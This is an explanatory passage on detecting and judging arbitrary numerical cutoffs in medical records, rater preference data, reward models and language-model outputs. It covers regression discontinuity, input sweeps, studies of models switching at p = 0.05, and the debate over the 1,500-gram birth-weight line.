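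### Confirming a jump on held-out records

An auditor can protect against false jumps by setting some records aside before searching. After searching the rest, the auditor writes down the input, value and direction of the most promising jump, and tests only that jump on the records set aside. Since this is a single test, the usual 5% significance level applies. Estimating the jump's size from the records set aside also avoids the exaggeration that comes from picking the largest jump.

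In *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation* (2007), Card, Mas and Rothstein used this approach to study whether white residents leave a neighbourhood faster once its minority share passes a certain point. For Chicago between 1970 and 1980, they searched two thirds of the city's census tracts and placed the tipping point at a minority share of 5.7%. They used only the remaining third to plot how the white population changed on either side of that point.

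Splitting the records makes weak cutoffs harder to find. If an auditor divided the bypass records in half, the drop at 80 would be about 2.4 standard errors in each half, down from 3.4 in the full data. A search of 600 places with similar amounts of data would usually turn up a larger jump by chance. The auditor could test ten candidates in the second half instead of one, but would then have to test each at the 0.5% level.

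A random split also cannot reveal errors that both halves share. In the intensive-care records where someone had replaced missing oxygen readings with the average, the false drop at 332 would appear in both halves. Splitting by hospital or year is a harder test, because the held-out records may not have the same errors. But if the jump is missing from the second hospital, the cutoff may still be real in the first. Card and colleagues found that tipping points differed between cities and were higher where white residents had more tolerant racial attitudes. Informal cutoffs in medicine could also vary between hospitals.

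### Searching ratings instead of treatments

The published tests of these three methods concern medicine, education and health insurance. Nobody appears to have published an adaptation to preference data.

The rater's decision would take the place of treatment. For individual ratings, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down, LoRD3 could work almost unchanged. The smooth model would predict approval from length, number of sources and other features, and LoRD3 would search the residuals for jumps.

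Cutoffs are harder to find in comparisons because each decision depends on two answers. Suppose raters mark down answers over 300 words. The log-odds of choosing answer A fall when A crosses 300 words, and rise by the same amount when answer B does. If an analyst plots A's length against B's, the jumps lie along two lines that cross where both answers are 300 words long, and LoRD3's straight cuts could find each line. Using only the difference in length would obscure the cutoff. Answers of 250 and 290 words differ by 40 words, as do answers of 290 and 330, but only the second pair straddles the cutoff.

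LoTTA would need larger changes. It requires approval to either only rise or only fall as the number of sources increases, but raters may welcome more sources only up to a point. It also uses outcomes to help locate the cutoff, but preference data contain no outcome separate from the rater's decision.

Differences between raters are a problem for both methods. *Bayesian regression discontinuity designs* discusses a milder version, in which some British family doctors prescribe statins by their own criteria. This weakens the link between the guideline and treatment, but the analysis still works if enough doctors follow the guideline. Raters with private rules may have no shared guideline. In the earlier example of five groups whose cutoffs ranged from two to six sources, the pooled comparisons contained no jump to find.

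One solution is to search each rater's decisions separately, but this takes many comparisons per person. In the three-source example, detecting the difference between 67% and 52% with 80% power takes about 160 pairs of each kind if the search tests a single cutoff named in advance. With 20 candidate cutoffs and a Bonferroni correction, it takes about 310 pairs of each kind per candidate.

For raters with fewer comparisons, an analyst could adapt the idea behind RDSGD and look for groups, such as raters with the same profession or the same version of the instructions. The analyst could also extend LoTTA so that each rater has a separate cutoff drawn from a common distribution. Data from prolific raters could then help narrow down the cutoffs of the others.

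Before searching for a cutoff, the auditor has to decide what to measure. A patient's record contains numbers such as age and blood pressure, but a chatbot's answer is text and has no natural running variable. *Mining Causality* (2024) suggests using a language model to generate candidates. In its sample prompt, the model plays a person facing a treatment decision and lists criteria that might determine eligibility. An auditor could instead ask the model how a hurried rater might judge an answer, and get suggestions such as the number of bullet points or the number of sentences before the main point.

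Each suggestion is only a guess and adds to the number of tests. Fifty features with 20 possible cutoffs each would require 1,000 tests, and under the Bonferroni correction a jump would have to exceed about 4.1 standard errors to be significant. Length in words is the best feature to test first, because many of the others are small counts, which make a cutoff hard to isolate.

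## Testing language models and reward models by changing one number

An auditor who can run a model can test it without any patient records. They describe a patient aged 79, change only the age to 80, and compare the two outputs. Repeating this across a range of values is called a sweep. The method works on any model that takes a number as input, including a language model given the number within a paragraph.

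### How a sweep works

The auditor writes a case with a blank where the number goes, fills the blank with each value in turn, and gives each version to the model in a new conversation. From a language model, they record the probability that it picks a given option, and from a reward model, the score. They then repeat the whole procedure with many other cases and several wordings. If $f(x, z_i)$ is the output for case $i$ when the number is $x$ and everything else in the case is $z_i$, the estimated jump at a cutoff $c$ is

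$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(c^{+}, z_i) - f(c^{-}, z_i)\right]$$

where $c^{+}$ and $c^{-}$ are the tested values just above and below the cutoff. With whole numbers, this difference includes some ordinary change, which the auditor can estimate from the steps on either side. Suppose a model recommends surgery with a probability of 62% at age 78, 61% at 79, 52% at 80 and 51% at 81. The drop at 80 is nine points, the neighbouring drops are one point each, and the estimated jump is −8 points. Its precision depends on the number of different cases. Asking about one case 1,000 times only shows how much the model's answers to that case vary.

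*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) varied the credit score of otherwise identical loan applicants from 500 to 850 and asked a language model what interest rate to charge and whether to approve the loan. The aim was to compare applicants described as Black with those described as white, and the gap in interest rates was widest at scores below 600. The same results could also show whether the model's answer changes abruptly at a particular score.

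Recording only the model's preferred answer can make a smooth change look like a sudden jump. If the probability of approval rises smoothly from 49.9% at a score of 679 to 50.1% at 680, a model set to give its most likely answer will deny the first loan and approve the second. Sampling many answers avoids this, but reading the probabilities directly is better where the developer allows it. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) does so for mortgage decisions. It blocks every token (unit of text) except "A" for approval and "B" for denial, then compares the model's internal scores for the two. These scores can also reveal a jump that sampling would miss. If the log-odds of approval rise from 5 to 7 at some credit score, the probability rises only from 99.3% to 99.9%, a difference that 100 sampled answers would rarely show.

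A forced choice can mislead if the model would normally refuse to answer. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) computed the probability of every valid reply when a model is asked for a random whole number. The main analysis left out models that gave a valid reply less than 10% of the time, because those replies represent little of their behavior. An auditor who blocks all tokens except valid replies should first check how often the model gives a valid reply without the block.

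### Why a sweep needs fewer assumptions

A sweep compares a patient with a copy of the same patient in which only one number differs, whereas regression discontinuity on hospital records compares different patients and has to assume that nothing else about them changes at the cutoff. Because the auditor sets the number, the sweep is an experiment, and hidden severity, selective admission and rounded measurements can't bias the comparison. The auditor also doesn't need to choose a bandwidth, because they can generate as many cases next to the cutoff as they want.

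The sweep also separates inputs that change together in real records, such as age and the frailty assessment in the earlier hospital example. The auditor would test how the assessment affects the score separately, by adding and removing it.

The altered case has to make sense, so changing the age in a record also means changing any date of birth. The cases should resemble those the model will handle in use, because a model may apply a cutoff only in borderline cases. A sweep measures only the model, so calling the jump inherited requires evidence that the people who produced the training data had the same cutoff.

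### The 0.05 threshold in statistics

The clearest published evidence of a numerical cutoff in language models concerns the p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect. Researchers conventionally call a result "statistically significant" when its p-value is below 0.05. Many treat results on either side of 0.05 as different in kind, although p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 represent almost the same evidence.

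McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, gave 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic three questions that two of them had earlier put to human researchers. The first described a trial in which cancer patients lived 8.2 months on average in group A and 7.5 months in group B, and asked which statement best summarised the results. The second described a trial in which 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B, and asked whether a new patient would be more likely to recover on drug A. The third asked which of the two drugs to recommend. Each time, option A favoured group A or drug A, and the other options included "cannot be determined" or "no difference".

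They ran each question 100 times at each p-value, in August and September 2024. The table shows how many of the 100 answers were option A at p-values of 0.049, 0.051, 0.099 and 0.101, in that order.

| Model | Describing the results | Predicting recovery | Recommending a drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100, 94, 95, 79 | 100, 31, 10, 0 | 100, 99, 92, 36 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100, 99, 18, 0 | 100, 100, 100, 100 |
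| GPT-4 Turbo | 100, 100, 100, 90 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| GPT-4 | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100, 1, 0, 0 | 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98, 97, 28, 12 | 100, 4, 0, 0 | 100, 63, 19, 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100, 100, 33, 8 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 100, 7, 0, 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 6, 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 100, 100, 99, 99 | 75, 23, 10, 7 | 71, 25, 16, 14 |
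| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 100, 99, 0, 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 100, 2, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 80, 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100, 100, 31, 0 | 100, 93, 1, 0 | 100, 1, 0, 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100, 100 |

On the prediction question, nine of the 12 models chose option A at least 50 fewer times at $p = 0.051$ than at $p = 0.049$. The evidence barely differs between those values. Without any prior information about the drugs, the probability that drug A is better is $1 - p/2$, which falls from 97.55% to 97.45%.

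Only the p-value varies between the prompts, so a model that requires a certain strength of evidence has to switch its answer somewhere, as the best guess about the abalone does. A sudden switch therefore doesn't show by itself that the model inherited a threshold. The location of the switch is more suspicious, because so many models switch at the conventional threshold. The description question gives stronger evidence still, because 8.2 months is longer than 7.5 whatever the p-value, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered correctly 100 times at 0.049 and never at 0.051.

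The wording of the answer options made a large difference on that question. The table shows a short version. In a longer version, each option began "Speaking only of the subjects who took part in this particular study", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered correctly every time. It may have treated the short version as a question about patients in general. But even with the longer wording, Claude 3 Opus dropped from 100 correct answers to 41, so the ambiguity does not explain every jump.

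The tested values are too far apart to locate some of the changes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's recommendations of drug A fell from 99 at 0.051 to none at 0.099, which could be a jump or a steep slope. Most of the drop in GPT-4o Mini's predictions came in the same interval. McShane and colleagues describe every ChatGPT model as switching at 0.05 on the prediction question, but GPT-4o Mini did so only when the prompt included extra guidance. Testing in steps of 0.002 would show where each curve drops.

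One version of the prompts included guidance meant to prevent the error, quoting the American Statistical Association's principle that conclusions should not depend only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. At a p-value of 0.051, this guidance reduced GPT-4o Mini's choices of option A on the prediction question from 99 to 13, and Claude 3 Haiku's from 100 to 17. McShane and colleagues suggest that the reminder may make models give p-values and thresholds more weight, though they did not test this explanation.

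The experiment used only two study summaries, so the 100 repetitions don't show how the models would respond to other drugs or effect sizes. The researchers also set temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to 1 for ChatGPT and Gemini but to 0.5 for Claude. Under the standard definition, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds between two one-token answers, turning a 60% preference into 69%. This makes Claude's curves somewhat steeper, but it could hardly create a drop from 100 to 0 between such similar prompts.

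In a later test, o3-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in January 2025, also switched its answers at 0.05 on the prediction and recommendation questions. In Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* (2025), McShane speculates that newer models may follow the convention more closely because they imitate people better. The tested models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on the leading models of late 2026.

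The models probably inherited the cutoff from human writing. In the earlier studies, researchers also switched at 0.05, and statisticians did so to a lesser degree. When asked to explain its answers, GPT-4o cited the 5% significance level. But textbooks state the 0.05 rule, so the models could have learned it as a written convention, from researchers' misuse of it, or from both. The experiment cannot separate these sources because it did not compare training stages.

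Changing the stakes would also help. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) requires a model's decision threshold to move in the right direction, and by the right amount, when the harm from errors changes. If drug A had severe side effects, a careful adviser would want stronger evidence before recommending it, whereas a model that still switched at exactly 0.05 would be following the convention.

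### Round numbers in the answer

A model that tends to answer in round numbers does not necessarily react to round numbers in its input. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) had four OpenAI models allocate money among 20 investment products for 1,000 invented clients. Without web search, 89% to 100% of each model's allocations were multiples of 5%, compared with about 20% if every whole-number percentage were equally likely. When the models had to search the web first, the share fell to 63% to 69% for the three GPT-5.4 models, but only to 96% for GPT-4o.

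The estimate of a jump should average over many cases, because rounding also produces steps, and their location depends on the whole case. Suppose the ideal share of stocks is 110 minus the client's age, and the model rounds it to the nearest five. The ideal is 63% at age 47 and 62% at 48, so the recommendation drops from 65% to 60%. For a client whose savings justify two percentage points more in stocks, the same drop comes between 49 and 50. Averaged over clients with varied savings, the steps merge into a decline of about one point per year. If the model also cut stocks by ten points at 65, the average would fall by about 11 points at that age.

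The investment study could not have found such a rule, because its clients had only 11 distinct ages between 25 and 75. It was designed to measure how much each client characteristic affected the portfolio, and self-reported risk tolerance dominated most decisions. A similar study with clients aged 64 and 65 could test for a jump at retirement age.

In an early sweep, *CBEVAL* (Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues, 2024) asked GPT-4o Mini which of two stocks it would buy if one of them lost money a given percentage of the time, and tried every percentage from 0 to 100. The probability of choosing one stock should have fallen steadily, but it peaked at multiples of ten. The model seems to have treated 30% differently from both 29% and 31%, whereas a cutoff would separate all the values below it from all those above.

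A spike at a single percentage can look like a jump if the analysis is careless. Suppose the probability is the same at every percentage except 30, where it is ten points higher. Fitting one line to the values from 25 to 29 and another to those from 30 to 34 gives a false jump of six points at 30. Leaving 30 out of the fit, as in the donut check, removes the false jump.

Shaikh and colleagues also had a model grade 1,000 student essays out of 100, and found that the grades clustered at multiples of five. This is again a pattern in the model's output, but it could matter for training, because a developer who labels every essay above 70 as good would place the cutoff at a grade that many essays receive.

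Whether a model favors round numbers also depends on the task. Ansari found that instruction-tuned models almost never choose multiples of ten when asked for a random number, which is perhaps the opposite of what one would expect from the portfolios and grades. An auditor therefore can't infer how a model treats 80-year-olds from how it handles numbers in general.

### Copying human decisions

A language model could also pick up a cutoff from its prompt, for instance if a hospital includes past decisions as examples. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested how readily GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B copy reported human choices, but they did not test cutoffs. In one experiment, the models read about an invented study in which people either avoided losses or sought gains, then chose whether to accept coin tosses that would win them $6 or lose them between $2 and $7.

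The researchers summarised each model's choices as a loss-aversion ratio, which is 1 when losses and gains count equally. GPT-4o's ratio was about 1.26 after it read about an invented study of 10,583 loss-averse people, 1.22 when the study had 43 such people, and 1.07 when the people were gain-seekers. Qwen's ratios were 1.74, 1.74 and about 0.94. The number of people in the study made almost no difference.

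In another experiment, the models were given the abstract of a real scientific paper before choosing. GPT-4o's ratio was 1.79 after an abstract that reported strong loss aversion, 1.04 after one that reported very little, and 1.09 with no abstract. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that research on human biases can become self-fulfilling. But the prompt told the models to answer using only the information in the abstract, so some of the effect may have come from following that instruction.

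These experiments show copying within a conversation, which may work differently from learning during training. But they suggest that an auditor could run the age sweep twice, once without examples and once after showing the model cases in which surgeons operated less often on patients aged 80 or older. If a jump appears only in the second run, it comes from the examples, and removing them would correct it.

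These results also support using a new conversation for each value. When GPT-4o considered all the coin tosses together, the reported human behaviour affected its choices only where the possible gain and loss were equal. A model might similarly treat patients aged 79 and 80 alike when shown both together, but differently when shown each separately.

*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 18 physicians and 17 psychologists. The models and the professionals read fictional cases of people with conditions such as autism and ADHD, rated each person's functioning from 1 to 5, and decided whether the person needed long-term care or assistance. Under Polish rules, a "yes" can bring the person substantial benefits.

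If people and models decided by a cutoff on the functioning scale, they should usually answer "yes" below some rating and rarely above it. The researchers found no significant relationship between the ratings and the number of "yes" answers in either group. However, they appear to have compared each participant's totals, which would show whether participants who gave lower ratings overall granted support more often, but not whether each participant granted support to the people they rated lowest. The analysis could therefore miss a cutoff. The models granted support about as often as physicians and less often than psychologists, but the study did not trace the resemblance to physicians to any training data.

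### Tracing a jump to its source

Once a sweep finds a jump, the auditor can repeat the sweep on earlier versions of the model. A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers to make an instruction-tuned model, and often train that further against a reward model. A jump already present in the base model probably comes from the text that model was trained on. A jump that first appears after instruction tuning points to the example answers, and one that appears or grows during reward training points to the reward model.

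Ansari's study of 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models is a good template for this comparison. In the base models, multiples of ten had 0.92 to 1.12 times the probability they would have if all numbers were equally likely. In the tuned models, they had only 0.00 to 0.12 times that probability, so the models avoided round numbers only after tuning. The base models already avoided the lowest and highest allowed numbers, and the tuned models avoided them almost completely.

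Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so a fair comparison between a base model and its tuned version has to make both answer at the same point in the text. Ansari gave the base models two worked examples ending in "A:" and started the tuned models' replies with "Answer:". Even then, many released models have had both instruction tuning and reward training, and separating their effects requires intermediate versions that may be available only to the developer.

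If a reward model is available, the auditor can sweep it directly and compare its jump with the jump in raters' choices, as in the three-place audit. The auditor can also check whether the reward jump is large enough to explain how much the language model's jump grew during reward training. Under the step-reward formula, ideal reward training adds the reward jump divided by $\beta$ to the jump in the language model's log-odds. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward jump of 0.05 would add 0.5. Growth much larger than that would suggest another source.

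The reward model may not have learned the jump from its raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models' values differed with their base model, even after controlling for the source and amount of preference data. A useful test would therefore be to train two reward models on the same comparisons, starting from different base models. If only one had a jump, the comparisons alone could not explain it.

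A jump at a cutoff could also come from chance in training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examined 32 cognitive biases by training the same base model on the same instructions with different random seeds. It also swapped instruction datasets between models that had different patterns of bias. It attributes the biases mainly to pretraining, though fine-tuning can shift them. An auditor could make the same swap to see whether the jump follows the dataset or stays with the base model.

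The jump might also come from the digits themselves. *Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) found that small digits are more common than large ones in a large pretraining corpus, and that language models also produce them too often. On arithmetic problems whose correct answers used every digit equally often, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits in Mistral-7B's answers, instead of 10%. This bias affects the numbers models write, but how a model splits a number into tokens could also affect how it reads that number.

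Writing the ages as "seventy-nine" and "eighty" removes the digits. If the jump disappears, the digits or their tokens probably caused it. If it remains, left-digit bias is still possible, because the first word changes just as the first digit did. Giving the age in months is a stricter test, because turning 80 then means going from 959 to 960, and both numbers start with 9. A jump at 960 months would suggest the model responds to the age itself. No jump would be harder to interpret, because the model might fail to convert months to years.

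The auditor repeats the estimate at fake cutoffs of 70, 77, 78, 82, 83 and 90 to distinguish an effect specific to 80 from a general response to round numbers or first digits.

In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) found a single neuron in the model Qwen3-4B that affects which number it picks. When they switched the neuron off and asked for a number between 1 and 40 in new wordings, the share of answers that were 17 rose from 2% to 77%. They state that such interventions do not establish where the preference came from in training. Similarly, a neuron that controls a jump at 80 would be a possible place to intervene, but finding it would not show whether the jump came from doctors, textbooks or raters.

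### Jumps created by the rating scale

Language models are often used to grade answers with whole-number scores, commonly from 1 to 5. As in the portfolio example, rounding can turn a small change in quality into a full point, and averaging over varied answers smooths out these steps. The maximum score can also hide a penalty. Suppose a grader can give fractional scores and deducts half a point from answers over 300 words. An answer worth 4 drops to 3.5, but one worth 5.5 on an unlimited scale scores 5 with or without the deduction. An auditor might wrongly conclude that the grader penalises length only in weaker answers.

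A limit on the scale cannot by itself create a jump at 300 words if quality changes smoothly there, but it can hide a jump, shrink it, or make it look different in two groups. A habit of avoiding extreme scores, which *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) examines in clinical scoring, could also shrink a jump.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studied how earlier scores influence a model's grading on a 5-point scale, and tested whether grades fell mainly because they had started near the top. The drops were somewhat larger near the top, but grades that started further away still fell by 0.23 points on average (interval 0.10 to 0.34), so the ceiling did not fully explain the drops. An auditor could likewise re-estimate a jump using only answers that score between 2 and 4 on both sides of the cutoff, though this would miss the largest penalties.

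Reversing the scale tests whether a grader tends to output particular numbers regardless of their meaning. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) swaps the meanings of high and low scores, converts the results back to a common scale, and checks whether they differ more than repeated gradings on the same scale do. A real penalty at 300 words should remain after the swap, while an apparent one caused by a tendency to output "4" should change.

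*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that treating ordered categories as evenly spaced numbers distorts estimated effects, no matter how many ratings are collected. The threshold models of Afsharrad and colleagues avoid this distortion. One version also lets the boundaries for preferring the first answer differ from those for preferring the second, which would help if raters favour whichever answer they see first.

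### A missing study of preference data

Nobody appears to have published a regression discontinuity study of preference data or of a reward model. The necessary methods exist, and a study of answer length could combine them as follows.

The researchers would start with a dataset that identifies its raters, and pick candidate cutoffs before looking at the raters' choices. If the rating instructions include a word limit, that is the obvious candidate. Otherwise, the researchers could search for a cutoff and confirm it on held-out comparisons. For a candidate of 300 words, they would estimate the jump in raters' choices there, then repeat the estimate at fake cutoffs such as 270 and 330.

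Existing answers of 295 and 305 words may differ in many other ways, so the researchers would next run an experiment. They would edit each of 500 answers to 285, 295, 305 and 315 words without changing its facts or structure. New raters would compare neighbouring versions without knowing the purpose. If length mattered only through the cutoff, their choices would split evenly between 285 and 295 words and between 305 and 315, but not between 295 and 305. To detect a 55 to 45 split across the cutoff (a reward step of 0.2) with 80% power, the researchers would need about 1,560 comparisons that cross the cutoff and as many that do not.

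The reward model would score the same versions. For each answer, the estimated step is the change across the cutoff minus the average of the neighbouring changes:

$$\hat\delta = (r_{305} - r_{295}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(r_{295} - r_{285}) + (r_{315} - r_{305})\right]$$

This cancels a steady preference for longer or shorter answers. If incidental differences in editing shift each version's reward by 0.3 points (one standard deviation), averaging over 500 answers gives a standard error of 0.03, which is enough to detect a step of about 0.08 with 80% power. This requires only 2,000 scores, and the human comparisons would cost far more.

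Failing to find a step would be weak evidence that none exists unless the method could detect a real one. The researchers should also train reward models on copies of the dataset with a planted penalty of known size, at 300 words in one copy and at 340 in another. Repeating this with several random seeds and two base models would show how much the result depends on training. If a planted step of 0.2 appeared as a gentle slope in the reward model's scores, the model would be smoothing over cutoffs, and a null result on the original data could not rule out a cutoff among the raters.

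The editing is the weakest part of this design. Adding ten words to an answer always changes something besides its length, and a clumsy addition could lower the rating for that reason. Editing in two ways, by cutting long answers and by adding to short ones, would expose some of these effects. If ratings changed abruptly at 300 words under both methods, but not at 290 or 310, the change would be hard to attribute to the editing.

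## Telling an arbitrary cutoff from a justified one

Whether an abrupt change at a cutoff is wrong depends on what the rating or score is for, so an audit cannot establish this just by finding that ratings drop at 300 words or that risk scores rise at age 80. A step at age 18 is correct in software that checks who may sign a consent form, but hard to defend in a model that estimates pain.

### Four kinds of jump

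| Kind of jump | Example in outcomes | Example in ratings | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real change in the world | Accidents increase when wet roads freeze at 0 °C | A web form cuts off text after 280 characters | A mechanism that operates at that value, whatever people decide |
| Legal or contractual line | Americans become eligible for Medicare at 65 | A user asks for at most 300 words | A rule that covers this particular decision |
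| Useful simplification | A guideline says 90 when the best cutoff is 88 | Instructions penalise answers over 300 words because readers tend to lose interest at about that length | The best cutoff is nearby, and a simple rule saves time or prevents mistakes |
| Habit | Probably the drop in bypass surgery at 80 | A rater privately insists on three sources | None at that value |

Sudden changes in risk are probably rare in medicine, where risk usually rises gradually with age or a blood value. Legal cutoffs are common, but each one justifies a jump only in the decisions it governs. Turning 18 changes who can consent to treatment but not how much a fracture hurts, so the age of majority alone cannot justify the jump in opioid prescriptions at that birthday.

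Simplifications and habits are the hardest to tell apart, because both put a sharp line through something that changes gradually. They differ in how far the line is from the best place for it and how much harm that distance does.

### Where the curves cross

If only deaths matter, the expected benefit of treatment starts to exceed its harm where the risk of death without treatment rises above the risk with it. Lengerich and colleagues call this point the optimal threshold.

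In the blood-test example, untreated risk again rises from 16% at a value of 80 to 20% at 100. This time the treatment is hazardous, and everyone who receives it has a 17.6% risk of dying. The two risks are equal at 88. But the guideline sets the cutoff at 100, a rounder number, and doctors follow it strictly.

Patients between 88 and 100 now go without a treatment that would help them. The excess risk is zero at 88 and climbs to 2.4 percentage points just below 100. Let $n$ be the number of patients per unit of the blood value, $s$ the rate at which the gap between the curves widens, $x^*$ the crossing point and $c$ the cutoff. Then

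$$\text{excess deaths} = n\int_{x^*}^{c}\left[r_0(x) - r_1(x)\right]dx = \tfrac{1}{2}\,n\,s\,(c - x^*)^2$$

With 100 patients per unit and a gap that widens by 0.002 per unit, this comes to ½ × 100 × 0.002 × 12² = 14.4 deaths among the 1,200 patients in between. A cutoff of 76 would cause the same number of deaths, because patients would receive a treatment more dangerous than their illness.

The distance is squared, so a small error does little harm. A cutoff of 90 would cause only 0.4 excess deaths, so in this example it is a useful simplification, while 100 is a bad one. Being a round number is therefore not enough reason to reject a cutoff.

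The right cutoff depends on the treatment's side effects and expense. If treatment is worth these drawbacks only when it lowers the risk of death by at least one percentage point, it should start at 93. The death rate then drops by one point at 93 even though the cutoff is correct. A model trained on these records would still inherit the threshold and underestimate the untreated risk of patients above 93.

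### The marginal test

In practice nobody can draw both curves. A hospital that never treats patients below 100 has no record of how those patients do when treated. But regression discontinuity can estimate the effect of treatment at the cutoff, and that is enough for a simpler test.

Patients just short of the cutoff would gain about as much from treatment as those just past it. The cutoff is in the right place only when that gain equals the cost of treatment. If the gain is greater, the cutoff leaves out people who should be treated. If it is smaller, too many people are treated.

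In the example, treatment lowers mortality by 2.4 points at 100, well above the one point that would justify it, so the cutoff should be lower. The test doesn't show how much lower. Depending on how quickly the benefit shrinks below 100, treatment could stop being justified at 88 or at 70.

When resources are scarce, a cutoff can be correct even though everyone just short of it would benefit. If a ward has only ten beds, a decision to admit one more patient must also count what the displaced patient would have gained.

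### Newborns at 1,500 grams

The earlier example of rounded birth weights comes from a 2010 study by Douglas Almond, Joseph Doyle, Amanda Kowalski and Heidi Williams. They compared American newborns just under 1,500 grams, the limit for "very low birth weight", with those just over it. Lighter babies normally die more often, so if mortality is lower just below the limit, the extra care those babies receive is a natural explanation.

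One-year mortality was 0.95 percentage points lower for babies just below the 1,500-gram line than for those just above it, as noted earlier, and 28-day mortality was 0.88 points lower (standard error 0.38). The estimated extra hospital cost was about $4,000 per baby. Dividing that by the drop in one-year mortality gives roughly $420,000 for each death prevented, far less than the several million dollars at which American regulators usually value a life. By the marginal test, babies just over 1,500 grams should have had the same care.

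The dispute is about babies with rounded weights of 1,500 and 1,503 grams (53 ounces), which put them just on the side of the cutoff without the extra care. In *Running and Jumping Variables in RD Designs*, Barreca, Guldi and colleagues (2010) point out that precise scales are expensive, so poorer hospitals are more likely to round. Babies recorded at multiples of 100 grams more often had low Apgar scores, a rating of health minutes after birth. If frailer babies cluster just over the cutoff, mortality will be higher on that side even if the extra care has no effect.

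The table gives their estimates of one-year mortality just under 1,500 grams compared with just over it. The estimates use births within 85 grams of that cutoff, with standard errors clustered by gram of birth weight.

| Births included | Number of births | Difference in percentage points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 202,078 | −0.95 (0.47) |
| All with an Apgar score, adjusted for that score and family characteristics | 159,315 | −0.38 (0.25) |
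| Without multiples of 100 grams | 198,534 | −0.54 (0.31) |
| Without multiples of 100 grams or whole ounces | 53,974 | 0.00 (0.50) |

They also tried every multiple of 100 grams from 1,000 to 3,000, most of which have no medical significance. They estimated four measures of mortality at each weight, using births within 30 grams of it, and all 84 estimates showed fewer deaths just below the weight than just above it. This is the most damaging evidence against the original result, because extra care for babies under 1,500 grams cannot explain a difference in deaths at 2,200 grams.

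But their conclusion that the classification has no effect on mortality goes too far. A standard error of 0.50 gives an interval from about −1.0 to +1.0, which includes the original estimate. The last row is also hard to interpret. *Heaping-Induced Bias in Regression-Discontinuity Designs* (Barreca, Lindo and Waddell, 2011) reports that babies recorded in whole ounces tended to have better-off mothers and higher Apgar scores. A cluster of healthier babies at 1,503 grams would have hidden some of the benefit of care, so removing it should have increased the estimated benefit. The published critique, *Saving Babies?* (Barreca, Guldi and colleagues, 2011), makes the more defensible claim that the estimates are "highly sensitive" to leaving out births right at the line.

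Almond, Doyle and colleagues (2011), in *The Role of Hospital Heterogeneity in Measuring Marginal Returns to Medical Care*, replied that the estimated benefit shrinks without the disputed births but remains large. They found the benefit mainly in hospitals they classed as low-quality, where the estimates were similar with or without those births. If they are right, a single national cutoff is probably a poor fit, because babies just above it would gain from extra care in some hospitals and hardly at all in others.

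Later studies followed children beyond their first year. *Early Life Health Interventions and Academic Achievement* (Bharadwaj, Løken and Neilson, 2013) found lower mortality and better school results among children in Chile and Norway who received the extra care. *The Returns to Early-life Interventions for Very Low Birth Weight Children* (Chyn, Gold and Hastings, 2019) followed children born in Rhode Island and left out births within three grams of the line. Children born just under the line scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on tests, were 17.1 percentage points more likely to enrol in college, and had received $66,997 less in social spending by age 14.

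Those effects are surprisingly large for a difference in care that costs about $4,000. The sample had only 2,726 children, and fewer for outcomes such as college, so chance may have inflated the estimates. The study was also too small to confirm or exclude a one-point change in mortality. Still, even a tenth of the estimated saving in social spending would exceed the cost of the care. On balance, the evidence suggests the line is too low, though that evidence now comes more from schooling and later spending than from deaths.

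### The case for bright lines

Even a badly placed cutoff may be better than none. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers settle in advance, from standards, whose content a court or official decides after people have acted. For example, "treat at 100" is a rule, and "treat patients who are likely to benefit" is a standard. Kaplow argues that when people can learn what a rule requires more easily than what a standard requires, they are more likely to act as the law intends under the rule.

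In medicine, speed is another argument for a fixed cutoff. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues mostly oppose sorting patients into fixed risk groups, but accept that such groups help in emergencies, when staff have no time to deliberate. A written cutoff also means that two patients with the same blood value get the same treatment whoever is on duty, and it lets a doctor refuse a persistent family without arguing the case.

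The objection to a simple rule is that it wrongly includes some people and excludes others. Wynants and colleagues add that grouping people discards information because it treats everyone in a group as having the same risk. A cutoff doesn't always resist pressure either, since people can try to influence the measurement instead of the decision, as when head teachers recruit a 41st pupil to get smaller classes.

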